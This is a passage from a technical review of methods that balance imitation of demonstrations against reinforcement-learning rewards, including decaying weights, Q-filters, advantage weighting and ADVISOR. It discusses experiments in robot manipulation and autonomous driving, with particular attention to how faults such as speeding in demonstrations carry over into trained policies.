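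Other experiments confirm that the best weight depends on the task. In the racing study *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026), when the weight on matching a demonstrated style was raised from 0.5 to 1.6, the average offset from the reference fell from 0.38 to 0.27, but the lap time rose from 66.12 to 66.23 seconds. Too much imitation can also be dangerous. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (2025), the policy trained with a cloning weight of 1.0 had a collision rate of 48.8% and completed less of its route than at better weights.

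In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the imitation weight separately for each of their two benchmarks because imitating a mediocre expert can hold the policy back. Their method also withdraws the expert as training proceeds, so the weight applies only while the expert still takes part.

### Practice in late 2026

Many teams now train a policy first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes. The planner in *AXE*, for example, learns from driving logs and then trains with PPO in a simulator that ends the episode at the first collision or road departure. Teams differ in how much imitation they keep during the reinforcement learning stage.

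*Apollo World* (2026), a report on Baidu's driving simulator, describes a policy that controls the simulated traffic around the company's robotaxi software. The policy learns from recordings, then practises matching them from states it has reached itself, and finally trains with PPO on a reward. Imitation keeps a substantial weight in this last stage, with 0.5 on matching recorded actions and 0.1 on matching recorded positions. A reference-policy penalty with a weight of 0.3 also keeps the policy close to its earlier version.

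The reward also encourages imitation by penalizing a vehicle for straying from its recorded path or driving more than a set margin below its recorded speed. These penalties are smaller than the penalty of 2 for passing too close and the largest penalties, of 10 each, for collisions and for crossing hard boundaries such as barriers. The reward has no penalty for speeding, so if the recorded driver did 70 in a 60 zone, slowing to 60 could lower the reward, while staying at 70 would not.

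This objective is sensible for simulated traffic, because a robotaxi has to cope with people who speed, but it would be a poor one for the robotaxi itself.

The practice stage, which used imitation alone, lowered the share of simulated vehicles in collisions only from 1.60% to 1.51%. The final stage lowered it to 0.60% and raised the share reaching their goals from 81.4% to 83.4%. The vehicles' average distance from the recorded positions over four seconds rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78 metres. *Apollo World* does not test the imitation terms separately, so it is unclear whether the policy needs all of them.

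*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, took as little as possible from the recordings of its simulated training scenes. It adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that follows lanes and other vehicles but cannot turn at intersections. The adapted model came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim driving challenge. Its training was supervised, with no reinforcement learning, so it tests the value of human recordings as targets, not the balance between imitation and reward.

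The team let the model drive in reconstructed scenes and collected the states it reached. A program with access to the map then drew a path back to the centre of the route, shifted by up to half a metre to match where the human driver had positioned the car. When the program could not produce a path, the training loss penalised only coming within 0.3 metres of a road edge or obstacle. A separate rule-based layer controlled the speed. The average score over 433 test scenes, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.377 for the original model to 0.907.

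Directly imitating the human recordings of the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071, and removing a block of extra imitation examples raised it by 0.033. Four other changes to the use of human recordings, including using human speeds as targets, had no clear effect on the score, but each added between 3 and 18 scenes with an at-fault collision or a road departure. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because most of the variants were trained only once and the team used the same test scenes to develop the method.

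According to Gao and colleagues, the harm arises because once the car has left the human's path, the recording no longer matches its position or the current moment in the traffic. If the car reaches a junction two seconds late, copying the recorded driver's decision to go may send it into crossing traffic. Any method that compares the policy's own drive with the recorded one, including those of Zhang and colleagues and Baidu, carries this risk.

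Human recordings were still useful closer to where people had driven. Lao Siji also trained on 103,000 frames of ordinary human driving and 70,000 altered versions in which the car was slightly out of place, similar to ChauffeurNet's altered trajectories. Removing the altered frames lowered the score by 0.063.

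## Fading imitation out as training proceeds

A fixed imitation weight has to suit the whole of training, but demonstrations help most at the start. To drive in a nail, a robot hand must reach a hammer, grip it and swing it, which random finger movements almost never achieve. If the reward comes only when the nail is in, the policy has nothing to learn from until demonstrations bring it close to success. Later, when the policy succeeds about as often as the demonstrator, the same imitation loss holds it back from doing better.

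In the earlier speed example with quadratic penalties, gradually lowering the imitation weight from 1 to 0 would slow the car from 65 to 60 km/h.

### DAPG: a decaying demonstration term

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) introduced a widely cited version of this idea, the demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. They trained a simulated five-fingered hand to carry a ball to a target, turn a pen, open a latched door and hammer in a nail, using 25 demonstrations per task. People recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality for every task except turning the pen, which was too awkward without a sense of touch. The pen demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

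Training begins with behavioural cloning. The cloned policies usually failed. In the hammer task, the policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Reinforcement learning then continues with the gradient

g = Σ_π ∇log π(a | s) · A(s, a) + Σ_D ∇log π(a | s) · w_k

w_k = λ₀ · λ₁^k · max A

The first sum covers actions the policy has just taken, and the second covers the demonstrations. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and k counts training iterations. The demonstration term scales with the reward because max A is the largest advantage among the policy's recent actions. The team set λ₀ to 0.1 and λ₁ to 0.95, so a demonstrated action starts with a tenth of the weight of the policy's own best action.

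| Iteration | λ₀ · λ₁^k | Share of the starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.060 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.0077 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.6% |

Rajeswaran and colleagues assume that the demonstrated actions start out at least as good as the policy's own but would bias the gradient once the policy has caught up. They keep the imitation term after cloning because different parts of a demonstration become useful at different times. The recorded swing, for example, is of little use until the hand can hold the hammer.

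The next table shows how long training took to reach 90% success. DAPG received a reward only for completing the task. The comparison, reinforcement learning without demonstrations, used a hand-designed reward that also gave credit for intermediate steps.

| Task | DAPG: iterations | DAPG: robot hours | No demonstrations: iterations | No demonstrations: robot hours | DAPG weight remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
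| Carry a ball | 52 | 5.8 | 880 | 98 | 7% |
| Hammer a nail | 55 | 6.1 | 448 | 50 | 6% |
| Open a door | 42 | 4.7 | 146 | 16 | 12% |
| Turn a pen | 30 | 3.3 | 864 | 96 | 21% |

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations solved only the pen task when given the completion reward alone, and it took 2,900 iterations. DAPG's largest reduction in training time, about 29-fold, was also on the pen task, but this excludes the time spent training the policy that supplied the demonstrations. DAPG also learned much faster than DDPGfD, an earlier method that adds demonstrations to the stored experience used to train the policy and critic.

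These comparisons show that demonstrations speed up learning, but not that the decay helps, because none of them includes a policy trained with a constant demonstration weight. All four policies also reached 90% success while the weight was still above zero.

### Kickstarting: how quickly to withdraw a teacher

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) did compare schedules in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their demonstrator is a trained teacher policy that can supply action probabilities in any state the student reaches. The training loss includes the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which measures how poorly the student predicts the teacher's actions, multiplied by a weight λ_k. In the main test, a small network taught a larger one on 30 game-like tasks in a 3D environment. The table gives scores after 10 billion frames, where 100 is human level.

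| Imitation weight | Final score |
|---|---|
| Teacher on its own | 39.7 |
| Student without a teacher | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 50.3 |

With a constant weight on the imitation loss, the student ended up barely better than its teacher and well below a student that had no teacher. Students trained with the faster fades scored eight or nine points higher than the one without a teacher, but those with the slowest fades had little or no advantage, even after another six billion frames of training on reward alone. The teacher's influence may have outlasted the imitation loss, or the student may have needed more time.

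### Schedules that respond to training

Fading imitation out on a preset schedule works only if the engineers guess correctly how fast the policy will learn. *EaDex* (2026), which trains robot hands from cheap and noisy demonstrations, instead lowers the imitation weights as the policy gets better at making contact with objects. Average success over nine tasks was 36.5%, compared with 23.5% when the weights were held constant. The comparison did not include a preset schedule, which might have done as well.

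Another approach adjusts the imitation weight according to recent loss. In *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) multiply the weight by 1.2 when a loss exceeds five times its moving average and by 0.8 when it falls below a fifth of that average. The paper describes this as the cloning loss, but the formula uses the symbol for the critic-based loss. In either case, the rule reacts only to sudden changes, because when a loss falls slowly, its moving average falls too. The rule can also raise the weight, so it balances the two objectives but may not fade imitation out. Wang and colleagues found that final performance still depended on the starting weight, especially where rewards were rare.

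Engineers can also set a target level of imitation and have training adjust the weight on the imitation reward to reach it. The racing study *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* does this with a reward that falls as the car moves away from a professional driver's line. The weight rises while the average imitation reward is below the target and falls once it is above.

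With automatic tuning, the best laps averaged 66.16 seconds, at 0.26 metres from the reference line. They were nearly as fast as the laps with a fixed weight of 0.5 and about as close to the line as those with a fixed weight of 1.6. The differences between automatic tuning and the 1.6 setting are within the reported uncertainty, so the main benefit of automatic tuning is avoiding a search for the right weight. The team picked both fixed weights after seeing the automatic run.

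The same target also worked on two other tracks, and the average offset stayed between 0.24 and 0.30 metres on all three. The offset ranged from 0.27 to 0.73 metres for a simpler method with a fixed weight of 1, although that method also lacked the main method's rewards for predicted future positions. The simpler method strayed furthest from the reference line on the third track, where it was 0.37 seconds faster than the main method.

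A target like this keeps imitation at a chosen level and never removes it. That suits the study, which aims to predict how a professional driver would handle a new car setup, but it would also preserve any fault in the driver's line.

### ANCHOR: fading a reference-policy penalty

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, fade out a reference-policy penalty. They pretrain a policy and a critic on recorded data, then continue training in simulation without the recordings. During this second stage, the policy maximises

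E[Q_t(s, a)] − β_t · KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_off(· | s) )

β_t = β₀ · max(1 − t/T, 0)

Here π_off is the frozen pretrained policy and t is the training step. The starting weight β₀ was between 0.2 and 1, depending on the task. The penalty reached zero after 40,000 to 160,000 of the 400,000 steps.

For a fixed β above zero, the ideal policy has a simple form:

π(a | s) ∝ π_off(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / β )

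Suppose the pretrained policy passes a parked vehicle closely 90% of the time and leaves a wide gap otherwise, and the critic scores the wide pass one point higher. The ideal policy still passes closely 77% of the time at β = 1, but only 6% of the time at β = 0.2.

The team measured the final success rate and the early drop, the fall from the starting success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps. The six tasks involve a four-legged robot in mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen, and a robot hand that opens a door or turns a pen. ANCHOR raised average success from 46% to 96%, with an average early drop of 12 percentage points. WSRL, the alternative with the highest final success rate, reached 84% with an early drop of 37 points. ANCHOR had some advantage because the team chose its settings separately for each task.

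Without any penalty, success fell sharply at the start of training in all three tasks the team tested. A constant penalty reduced this early drop but could limit final success, especially where the pretrained policy was weak.

The team also replaced the penalty with a cloning loss on the recorded data, with a weight that was either fixed or decreased linearly. The table gives averages over five training runs, with final success in percent and early drops in percentage points.

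| Training | Kitchen: final success | Kitchen: early drop | Pen: final success | Pen: early drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, fixed at 1 | 96 | 68 | 97 | 57 |
| Cloning, fixed at 10 | 57 | 22 | 93 | 7 |
| Cloning, fading from 1 | 99 | 69 | 95 | 62 |
| Cloning, fading from 10 | 99 | 11 | 98 | 15 |
| ANCHOR | 100 | 6 | 100 | 14 |

On the pen task, heavy fixed cloning was the most stable setting but had the lowest final success. It differed only slightly from heavy fading cloning, and the uncertainty ranges for their early drops overlap. The kitchen task gives much clearer evidence for fading, because heavy cloning ended at 57% success when fixed and 99% when faded. A starting weight of 1 was too low to prevent the early collapse in either task.

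Stronger imitation at the start hurt performance in a maze task, where raising the starting weight of the fading cloning loss from 1 to 10 lowered final success from 94% to 85% and increased the early drop from 23 to 31 points. The cloning runs also differed from ANCHOR in their access to recorded data and in how they trained the critic, so the table is stronger evidence about fading than about whether cloning or a KL penalty works better.

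Cho and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the total reward that training gives up compared with an optimal policy:

T₁ · Δ + C · Σ √δ_t + R

T₁ is the number of steps under the penalty, Δ is the pretrained policy's shortfall from the optimum, and δ_t is the KL distance allowed at step t. C is a constant that depends on the task, and R is the loss after the penalty ends. The first term shows why the fade should be short when the pretrained policy is weak, since each step spent close to that policy can lose up to Δ. The result relies on assumptions that a soft penalty does not guarantee, and it doesn't identify the best schedule.

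### Habits that outlast the imitation loss

Fading stops rewarding the policy for matching the demonstrations, but it does not undo what the policy has already learned. Suppose the critic in the parked-vehicle example assigns the same value to close and wide passes, as it would if the reward penalised only contact. The ideal policy then passes closely 90% of the time at every β above zero. At zero, the objective favours neither pass, so training can leave that 90% rate unchanged. ANCHOR's full objective also rewards varied actions, which might make close passes less frequent but would not favour the wider gap.

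DAPG provides some evidence that habits from demonstrations persist. Its reward covered only task completion, yet the trained hand moved much like a human one. Policies trained without demonstrations used odd grips and finger positions, even when given a more detailed reward. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up on real robot hands, describes the earlier DAPG policies as outperforming the demonstrations while keeping their style.

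The retained style was welcome in these tasks, but a bad habit that did not affect task completion could persist in the same way. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged style from videos, and the demonstrations still had some weight in training when the policies became successful.

The racing study gives an example of the reward overriding a driver's action. In one reference lap, the human driver lifted off the throttle before braking at two points on the track. The trained policy stayed on the throttle and gained time. The reward for progress discouraged the early lift, and the imitation reward did not encourage it because that reward covered only the car's line. However, the team attributes the driver's suboptimal actions to disturbances on the track, so the policy may never have learned a habit of lifting early from cloning.

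None of these studies ran the direct test of putting a known fault into the demonstrations and measuring how often the policy repeats it before, during and after the fade.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can also erase useful behaviour. The same network chooses actions in every situation, so an update that improves behaviour in one situation can worsen it in another. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a pretrained policy at first rarely reaches the states where its skills matter. For example, a car that keeps crashing at the first junction gets no practice at the motorway merge later on the route. By the time it gets past the junction, it may have forgotten how to merge.

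In the dungeon game NetHack, a policy cloned from a rule-based program scored just over 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it never recovered. Adding a kickstarting penalty for diverging from the frozen pretrained policy raised the score to over 10,000.

The same kickstarting penalty failed completely on a robot task with four stages, where the pretrained policy knew only the last two. The penalty applies in whatever states the new policy visits, so in the first two stages it forced the robot to copy a policy that had never learned them. A cloning loss applied only in states from pretraining worked better. It let the robot learn the early stages freely while keeping its later skills, and the robot completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning did hardly better than training from scratch.

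These results show a risk of fading imitation on a fixed schedule. After 100 iterations, DAPG's demonstration weight is down to 0.6% of its starting value, whether or not the hand has learned to pick up the hammer. If it has not, the demonstrations of the swing will have almost no influence by the time the policy starts learning to swing.

Forgetting might remove faults as well as skills. Wołczyk and colleagues found that policies which relearned a lost skill ended up quite different from the pretrained ones, which suggests that training had produced a new solution. But they measured performance and did not check for faults, and a policy that has to relearn a skill loses much of the benefit of pretraining.

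A cloning loss does not always prevent an early drop in success. *Simple Flow Gradient* (November 2026) fine-tuned a policy that initially succeeded about half the time. Even with a cloning loss and demonstrations in the training batches, success soon fell to zero and stayed there for a fifth to a third of training, before recovering to between 50% and 60%. Without the cloning loss, success stayed at zero for about half of training but ended at much the same level. Without the cloning loss or the demonstrations, it never recovered. A heavier cloning loss might have prevented the collapse, since in ANCHOR's kitchen task a fading weight of 10 prevented most of the early drop and a weight of 1 prevented almost none.

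## Imitating only good actions, and tests with faulty demonstrations

Fading reduces the influence of every demonstration at the same rate, whether the driver passes a parked vehicle carefully or carelessly. Selective methods give each recorded action its own imitation weight. Most use a critic to estimate which actions are worth copying, so they depend on the critic's accuracy.

### The Q-filter

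Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and stack objects with the help of 100 virtual-reality demonstrations. An ordinary cloning loss would have kept pulling the policy back to these demonstrations, which were far from perfect. The team therefore applied the loss only where the critic rated the demonstrated action a above the policy's own action π(s):

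L_BC = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖² · 1[ Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) ]

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Like imitation dropout, this *Q-filter* switches the imitation loss on or off for each example, but it does so based on the critic rather than at random.

Suppose a recorded driver passed a parked vehicle at 0.4 metres, and the policy would leave a full metre. Under the collision reward used in BC-SAC, which subtracts one point per metre of missing clearance, the close pass is worth −0.6 and the wide pass 0. The filter's choice depends on what the critic has learned:

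| Critic | Value of the demonstrated pass (0.4 m) | Value of the policy's pass (1 m) | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −0.6 | 0 | Off |
| Undervalues wide passes | −0.6 | −0.8 | On |

The second critic could arise if the policy had tried only a few wide passes and one had ended in a collision with an oncoming car. The imitation loss would then pull a good policy towards a faulty demonstration. The error can also persist, because a policy that makes fewer wide passes collects less of the experience that would correct the critic.

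The filter compares each demonstration with the current policy. If the policy would still scrape the parked vehicle, which has a value of −1, the 0.4-metre pass is an improvement and the filter keeps it. Once the policy has learned to leave more room, the filter drops the same demonstration, so imitation fades at a different time in each situation. If the reward ignores a fault, actions with and without the fault have the same true value, and whether the policy imitates the fault depends only on the critic's errors.

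*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so that the filter drops a demonstration only when the policy's action is clearly better. With a tolerance of 10% and a policy action valued at −0.55, the threshold is −0.605, so the filter keeps a demonstration valued at −0.6. The tolerance makes the filter less sensitive to small errors in the critic, but also makes it keep some slightly worse actions.

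The robot-arm demonstrations had known faults. In the sliding task, the arm must push a puck to a target beyond its reach, and only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. In the stacking task, the demonstrator occasionally dropped a block. The rewards discouraged both faults because they depended on the objects reaching their target positions. The policy trained with these rewards built three-block towers in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for a cloned policy, and was also much more successful at sliding the puck. The team did not count how often it still dropped blocks.

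The filter sped up learning on three-block towers but gave mixed results on taller ones. Nair and colleagues suggest that the more detailed reward for the taller towers made the policy less dependent on the demonstrations, so faults in them mattered less. Without any cloning loss, however, the policy took about twice as long to learn three-block towers and never learned to build taller ones.

### Weighting actions by their advantage

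The Q-filter treats an action that is slightly better than the policy's own in the same way as one that is far better. Two methods from 2020 use a sliding scale instead: advantage-weighted actor-critic, from Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, and critic-regularized regression (CRR), from Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*. Both multiply the log-likelihood of each recorded action by

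exp( A(s, a) / β )

As in DAPG, the advantage A(s, a) compares an action with the policy's average in that state, but here it is calculated from the critic's values. As with ANCHOR's penalty, a small β favours the best actions, and a very large β reduces the method to ordinary cloning.

Suppose 90% of the recorded drivers pass the parked vehicle at 0.4 metres and 10% pass it at 1 metre, with the same values as before. The table shows what a policy would learn from these recordings if the critic were accurate.

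| β | Weight of a wide pass relative to a close one | Close passes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 403 | 2% |

The close pass becomes rare but never disappears. CRR also has a yes-or-no version that keeps only actions with a positive advantage. A clone of these drivers has an average value of −0.54, so the close pass has an advantage of −0.06 and the filter drops it at once. But the margin is so small that a slight error in the critic would reverse the decision.

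Advantage weighting can only reweight actions that are in the data. If every driver passed at 0.4 metres, no value of β would produce a wider pass. Wang and colleagues prove this restriction for a simplified setting and present it as a safety feature, because the critic's estimates for untried actions are unreliable. However, the policy also keeps any fault that all the demonstrators share. AWAC can correct such a fault because it continues training on the policy's own experience, which can include better actions. *Robot Policy Transfer with Online Demonstrations* (2025) builds on AWAC to adapt existing robot policies with demonstrations that the robot requests during training.

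Wang and colleagues also warn against judging an action by a single outcome. In their example, one option pays either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other always pays 0.9. Two-thirds of the recorded choices are gambles. A filter that keeps only above-average outcomes keeps equal numbers of winning gambles and safe choices, so the policy would gamble half the time. Similarly, overtaking on a blind bend usually ends well, so such a filter would keep most recordings of it. A critic that averages over many outcomes can learn that the manoeuvre is risky.

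How strict the filter should be depends on the task. On simulated walking, CRR with a strict yes-or-no filter scored 951, while cloning scored 417. On a humanoid running task, CRR scored 226 with the same filter and 586 with a graded one, while cloning scored 382.

*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) tested how much bad data these methods can tolerate. The data came from simulated robots controlled by policies at various stages of training. The most difficult mixture contained 100,000 expert actions, 350,000 from intermediate policies and 6.5 million from low-scoring ones. The bad data showed clumsy control, which the reward scored low. Cloning deteriorated sharply as the share of bad data grew.

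Filtering out actions with a negative estimated advantage left the policy only a small part of each batch to learn from, because the critic typically rated more than half of the actions negative. Many estimates were also so close to zero that random error decided whether the filter kept the action. Grigsby and Qi had the policy train more often on actions with a high estimated advantage, and it then reached state-of-the-art scores even on very noisy data. These scores show that the policies no longer behaved like the poor demonstrators on average, but occasional lapses remain possible.

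The graded weights were also hard to set. Of nine variants, the one that scored highest on a simulated walker (4,509) scored lowest on a one-legged hopper (26, compared with 3,622 for the best variant). Grigsby and Qi used yes-or-no filters for the rest of their experiments.

### ADVISOR: imitating what the learner can reproduce

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presents ADVISOR, a method for the imitation gap, in which the teacher acts on information that the learner lacks. ADVISOR decides whether to imitate an action by checking whether the learner could reproduce it from its own observations, rather than by using the action's value.

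ADVISOR adds an auxiliary policy that trains only by imitation and receives the same observations as the learner. In each state, d(s) is the KL divergence between the teacher's choice and the auxiliary policy's prediction. The learner then trains on

w(s) · L_imit + (1 − w(s)) · L_RL,  with w(s) = exp( −α · d(s) )

Suppose α = 5 and the teacher drives a tall van. On an empty road, the teacher always stays in its lane, and the auxiliary policy predicts this with 99% probability, which gives an imitation weight of 0.95. Behind a parked vehicle, the teacher pulls out half the time, depending on oncoming traffic that the learner's camera cannot see. The auxiliary policy can do no better than 50%, so the weight falls to 0.03 and the learner has to use the reward to learn a safe way past.

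Weihs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of four doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the learner must discover. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which one gives 2. The teacher goes straight to that door. A learner that copies the teacher chooses among the three at random and averages −0.67. In the experiment, ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible result without the teacher's knowledge. Training on reward alone scored 0, and the best standard combination of imitation and reward scored −0.17.

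That teacher made no mistakes. Weihs and colleagues tested a faulty teacher in two grid mazes, which gave random advice once the learner came close to the goal. The table shows average rewards, out of a maximum of 1.

| Training | Maze with lava | Maze with walls |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 0.07 |
| Imitation and reward | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| ADVISOR | 0.94 | 0.31 |
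| ADVISOR with an intact teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The reward discouraged the fault because the agent received it only for reaching the goal. ADVISOR avoided almost all of the damage in the lava maze, but the faulty teacher still reduced its reward by two-thirds in the other maze.

Random advice is a favourable test for ADVISOR because no auxiliary policy can predict it. A consistent fault, such as always driving at 70 km/h in a 60 km/h zone, is easy to predict. ADVISOR's imitation weight would then be close to 1 and its reward weight close to 0, so even an explicit penalty for speeding would do little to correct it. Weihs and colleagues warn that policies trained on human supervision will reproduce human biases.

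### Demonstrations corrupted on purpose

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) dropped the imitation loss and used demonstrations as experience. Their algorithm, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), learns from the reward recorded with each demonstrated action and later applies the same update to its own driving.

Standard Q-learning fails on such data because, without examples of bad actions, it may raise the values of the alternatives along with those of the demonstrated actions. NAC's update adds a term that holds down the values of actions nobody demonstrated. The policy therefore follows the demonstrations at first, but a demonstrated action that earned a poor reward loses value.

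To create known faults, the team had a trained agent drive in the racing game Torcs and made it take the action with the lowest estimated value on 30%, 50% or 80% of steps. At 80%, the worst action is the most common one in the data, so a perfect clone would usually choose it. The reward rose with speed along the lane and fell by 10 points for damage, so these faults lowered it.

The corruption hurt cloning most. It hurt DQfD, which combines Q-learning with an imitation loss, less, and NAC did best. The team measured total reward and did not count how often each policy repeated the corrupted actions.

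A more direct test used a small grid world where two paths led to the goal and all the demonstrations took the longer one. The only penalty for taking the longer path was that the reward was discounted for arriving later. Both NAC and DQfD learned the longer path from the demonstrations. After practice, NAC switched to the shorter path, while DQfD did not. Gao and colleagues attribute this to DQfD's imitation loss, which kept pulling it back to the demonstrated path.

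The same pattern appeared with three non-expert human players, who each drove in Torcs for three hours. DQfD learned faster from their recordings at first, but NAC soon overtook it. The players' faults were not labelled, so this test shows only the effect on total reward.

### Controlling a skid with demonstrations from a driver who usually fails

Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, study how to control a car in oversteer, a task that people perform badly. Oversteer occurs when the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns more than the driver intends. In the simulation, the car is pushed sideways while travelling at about 70 km/h on a slippery three-lane road, and then has to avoid up to two obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead.

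A human driver using a racing wheel recorded 200 attempts, totaling 21 minutes of driving. When the kick and the obstacles were unpredictable, the same driver succeeded in about 15% of 100 test runs.

Lee and Kong explain why a fixed mixture such as BC-SAC has trouble with these demonstrations. When the demonstrated action in a state has a lower value than the best action, moving a small amount of probability from the demonstrated action to the best one increases the expected reward, but the cloning term penalizes this change.

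With only two actions, the resulting compromise is easy to calculate. Let Δ be the difference in value and λ the imitation weight. Leaving aside BC-SAC's bonus for varied actions, the combined objective is highest when the policy takes the worse, demonstrated action with probability

p = λ / Δ

or always, if λ is larger than Δ. With a difference of one point and λ = 0.1, the policy repeats the mistake 10% of the time. The controller acts 20 times a second, and one wrong action during a skid can make the car impossible to save.

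Another approach adds a bonus to the reward for resembling the demonstrations. Lee and Kong tested a version called adversarial motion priors (AMP), in which the bonus comes from a second network like those used in adversarial imitation. Because the critic learns to predict the combined reward, it overestimates the value of human mistakes. A Q-filter based on such a critic would have the same bias.

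Lee and Kong's own method, Q-Compared Soft Actor-Critic (QC-SAC), gives each demonstrated action a_d the weight

C(s, a_d) = max( Q(s, a_d) − Q(s, π(s)), 0 )

As with the Q-filter, the weight is zero if the demonstrated action is no better than the policy's own. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the difference. The reward term and the imitation weight both use the critic's values, so multiplying all rewards by ten would leave their balance largely unchanged, which would not be true with a fixed imitation weight.

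The imitation loss is the absolute difference between the two actions, which has an upper limit. The log-likelihood loss used in BC-SAC instead grows without limit as the probability the policy assigns to the human's action approaches zero.

QC-SAC also trains its critic on both the demonstrations and the policy's own driving. It adds an episode of the policy's driving to the demonstrations if that episode earns more reward than the average demonstration, so the policy increasingly imitates its own successes.

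The table shows the results of 500 test runs per method.

| Training | Regains control and avoids the obstacles |
|---|---|
| QC-SAC | 81.8% |
| Fixed mixture (BC-SAC) | 34.6% |
| Reward alone (SAC) | 19.0% |
| Imitation-shaped reward (AMP) | 8.6% |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% |

The fixed mixture did better than reward alone, so even poor demonstrations helped somewhat. The imitation-shaped reward did worse than using no demonstrations. Lee and Kong kept the imitation weight at 1 in all their experiments, and a smaller or fading weight might have helped BC-SAC.

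QC-SAC's advantage depended on the comparison of values, not only on the two additional components. When Lee and Kong added both components to BC-SAC, its reward during training improved slightly but stayed far below QC-SAC's. The comparison needed a well-trained critic, and QC-SAC's performance fell sharply when the critic no longer trained on the demonstrations. Without new episodes in the demonstration set, its performance began to decline after about 2,000 episodes, which Lee and Kong attribute to overfitting to the few human actions that passed the comparison.

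The demonstrator's faults were spins, collisions and road departures, and the reward subtracted 50 points for each. QC-SAC still failed in 91 of the 500 runs. Lee and Kong judged 87 of these unavoidable because obstacles completely blocked the direction the car was sliding. Excluding those runs, it failed in four of 413. The study does not show whether the policy kept any of the driver's steering habits that did not lead to failure.

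QC-SAC also depended heavily on the reward design. Halving the weight on stable, comfortable driving close to the original path reduced success to 38%. With 20% less road friction than in training, success fell to 37%. When the policy turned a physical steering wheel connected to the simulator, the success rate was 78.2%, close to the original result. Lee and Kong have not tested the policy in a real car.

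### Learning from a safe but slow controller

The demonstrator can also be a simple program that works but drives too cautiously. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated car behind two slow vehicles on a highway. To get past them, the car had to slow down, change lanes behind them and then overtake. A car trained with reinforcement learning rarely finds this manoeuvre because the first steps reduce the reward.

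A rule-based controller always escaped, but it chose speeds below those of the vehicles ahead. The reward was highest at 15 metres per second, so it penalised this caution. The team used a KL penalty, which faded during training, to keep the policy close to the controller. They also mixed 200 recorded episodes of the controller into the training data and added two points to the reward for every demonstrated action. The share of recorded data fell from 60% to zero over the first 1,000 episodes.

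| Driver | Escapes | Total reward | Average speed (m/s) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | 100% | 24.70 | 11.51 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% | 21.32 | 10.50 | 0% |
| With the KL penalty | 0% | 26.77 | 10.87 | 0% |
| With the recordings and bonus | 100% | 36.68 | 12.05 | 5% |
| With both | 100% | 44.92 | 12.55 | 0% |

The policy trained with both kept the useful manoeuvre and drove faster than its demonstrator. Its average speed was still well below 15 metres per second, though some of that gap is unavoidable because the car starts behind slow traffic. The fault became smaller but may not have disappeared.

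Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the bonus with an imitation loss and a Q-filter, but this worked less well. Their filter was stricter than the original because it allowed imitation only if the critic's value for the demonstrated action was already at least as high as its value for every alternative. Early in training, the critic would probably give a low value to slowing down behind the slow vehicles, so the filter may have rejected the actions that the policy most needed to learn. They did not test this explanation.

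A bonus for demonstrated actions helped in this study, whereas a reward shaped to encourage imitation did badly in the skid study. A likely reason is the quality of the demonstrations, since every recorded episode in this study ended in an escape. The bonus also applied only to recorded actions, which soon dropped out of training.

### Speeding in human driving logs

The most relevant test for road driving uses speeding, a fault that human drivers really have. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found speeding in more than 10% of the nuPlan training scenes in *Plan-R1*. In one test scene where the human driver was speeding, two planners trained on such recordings, Pluto and Diffusion Planner, also broke the limit.

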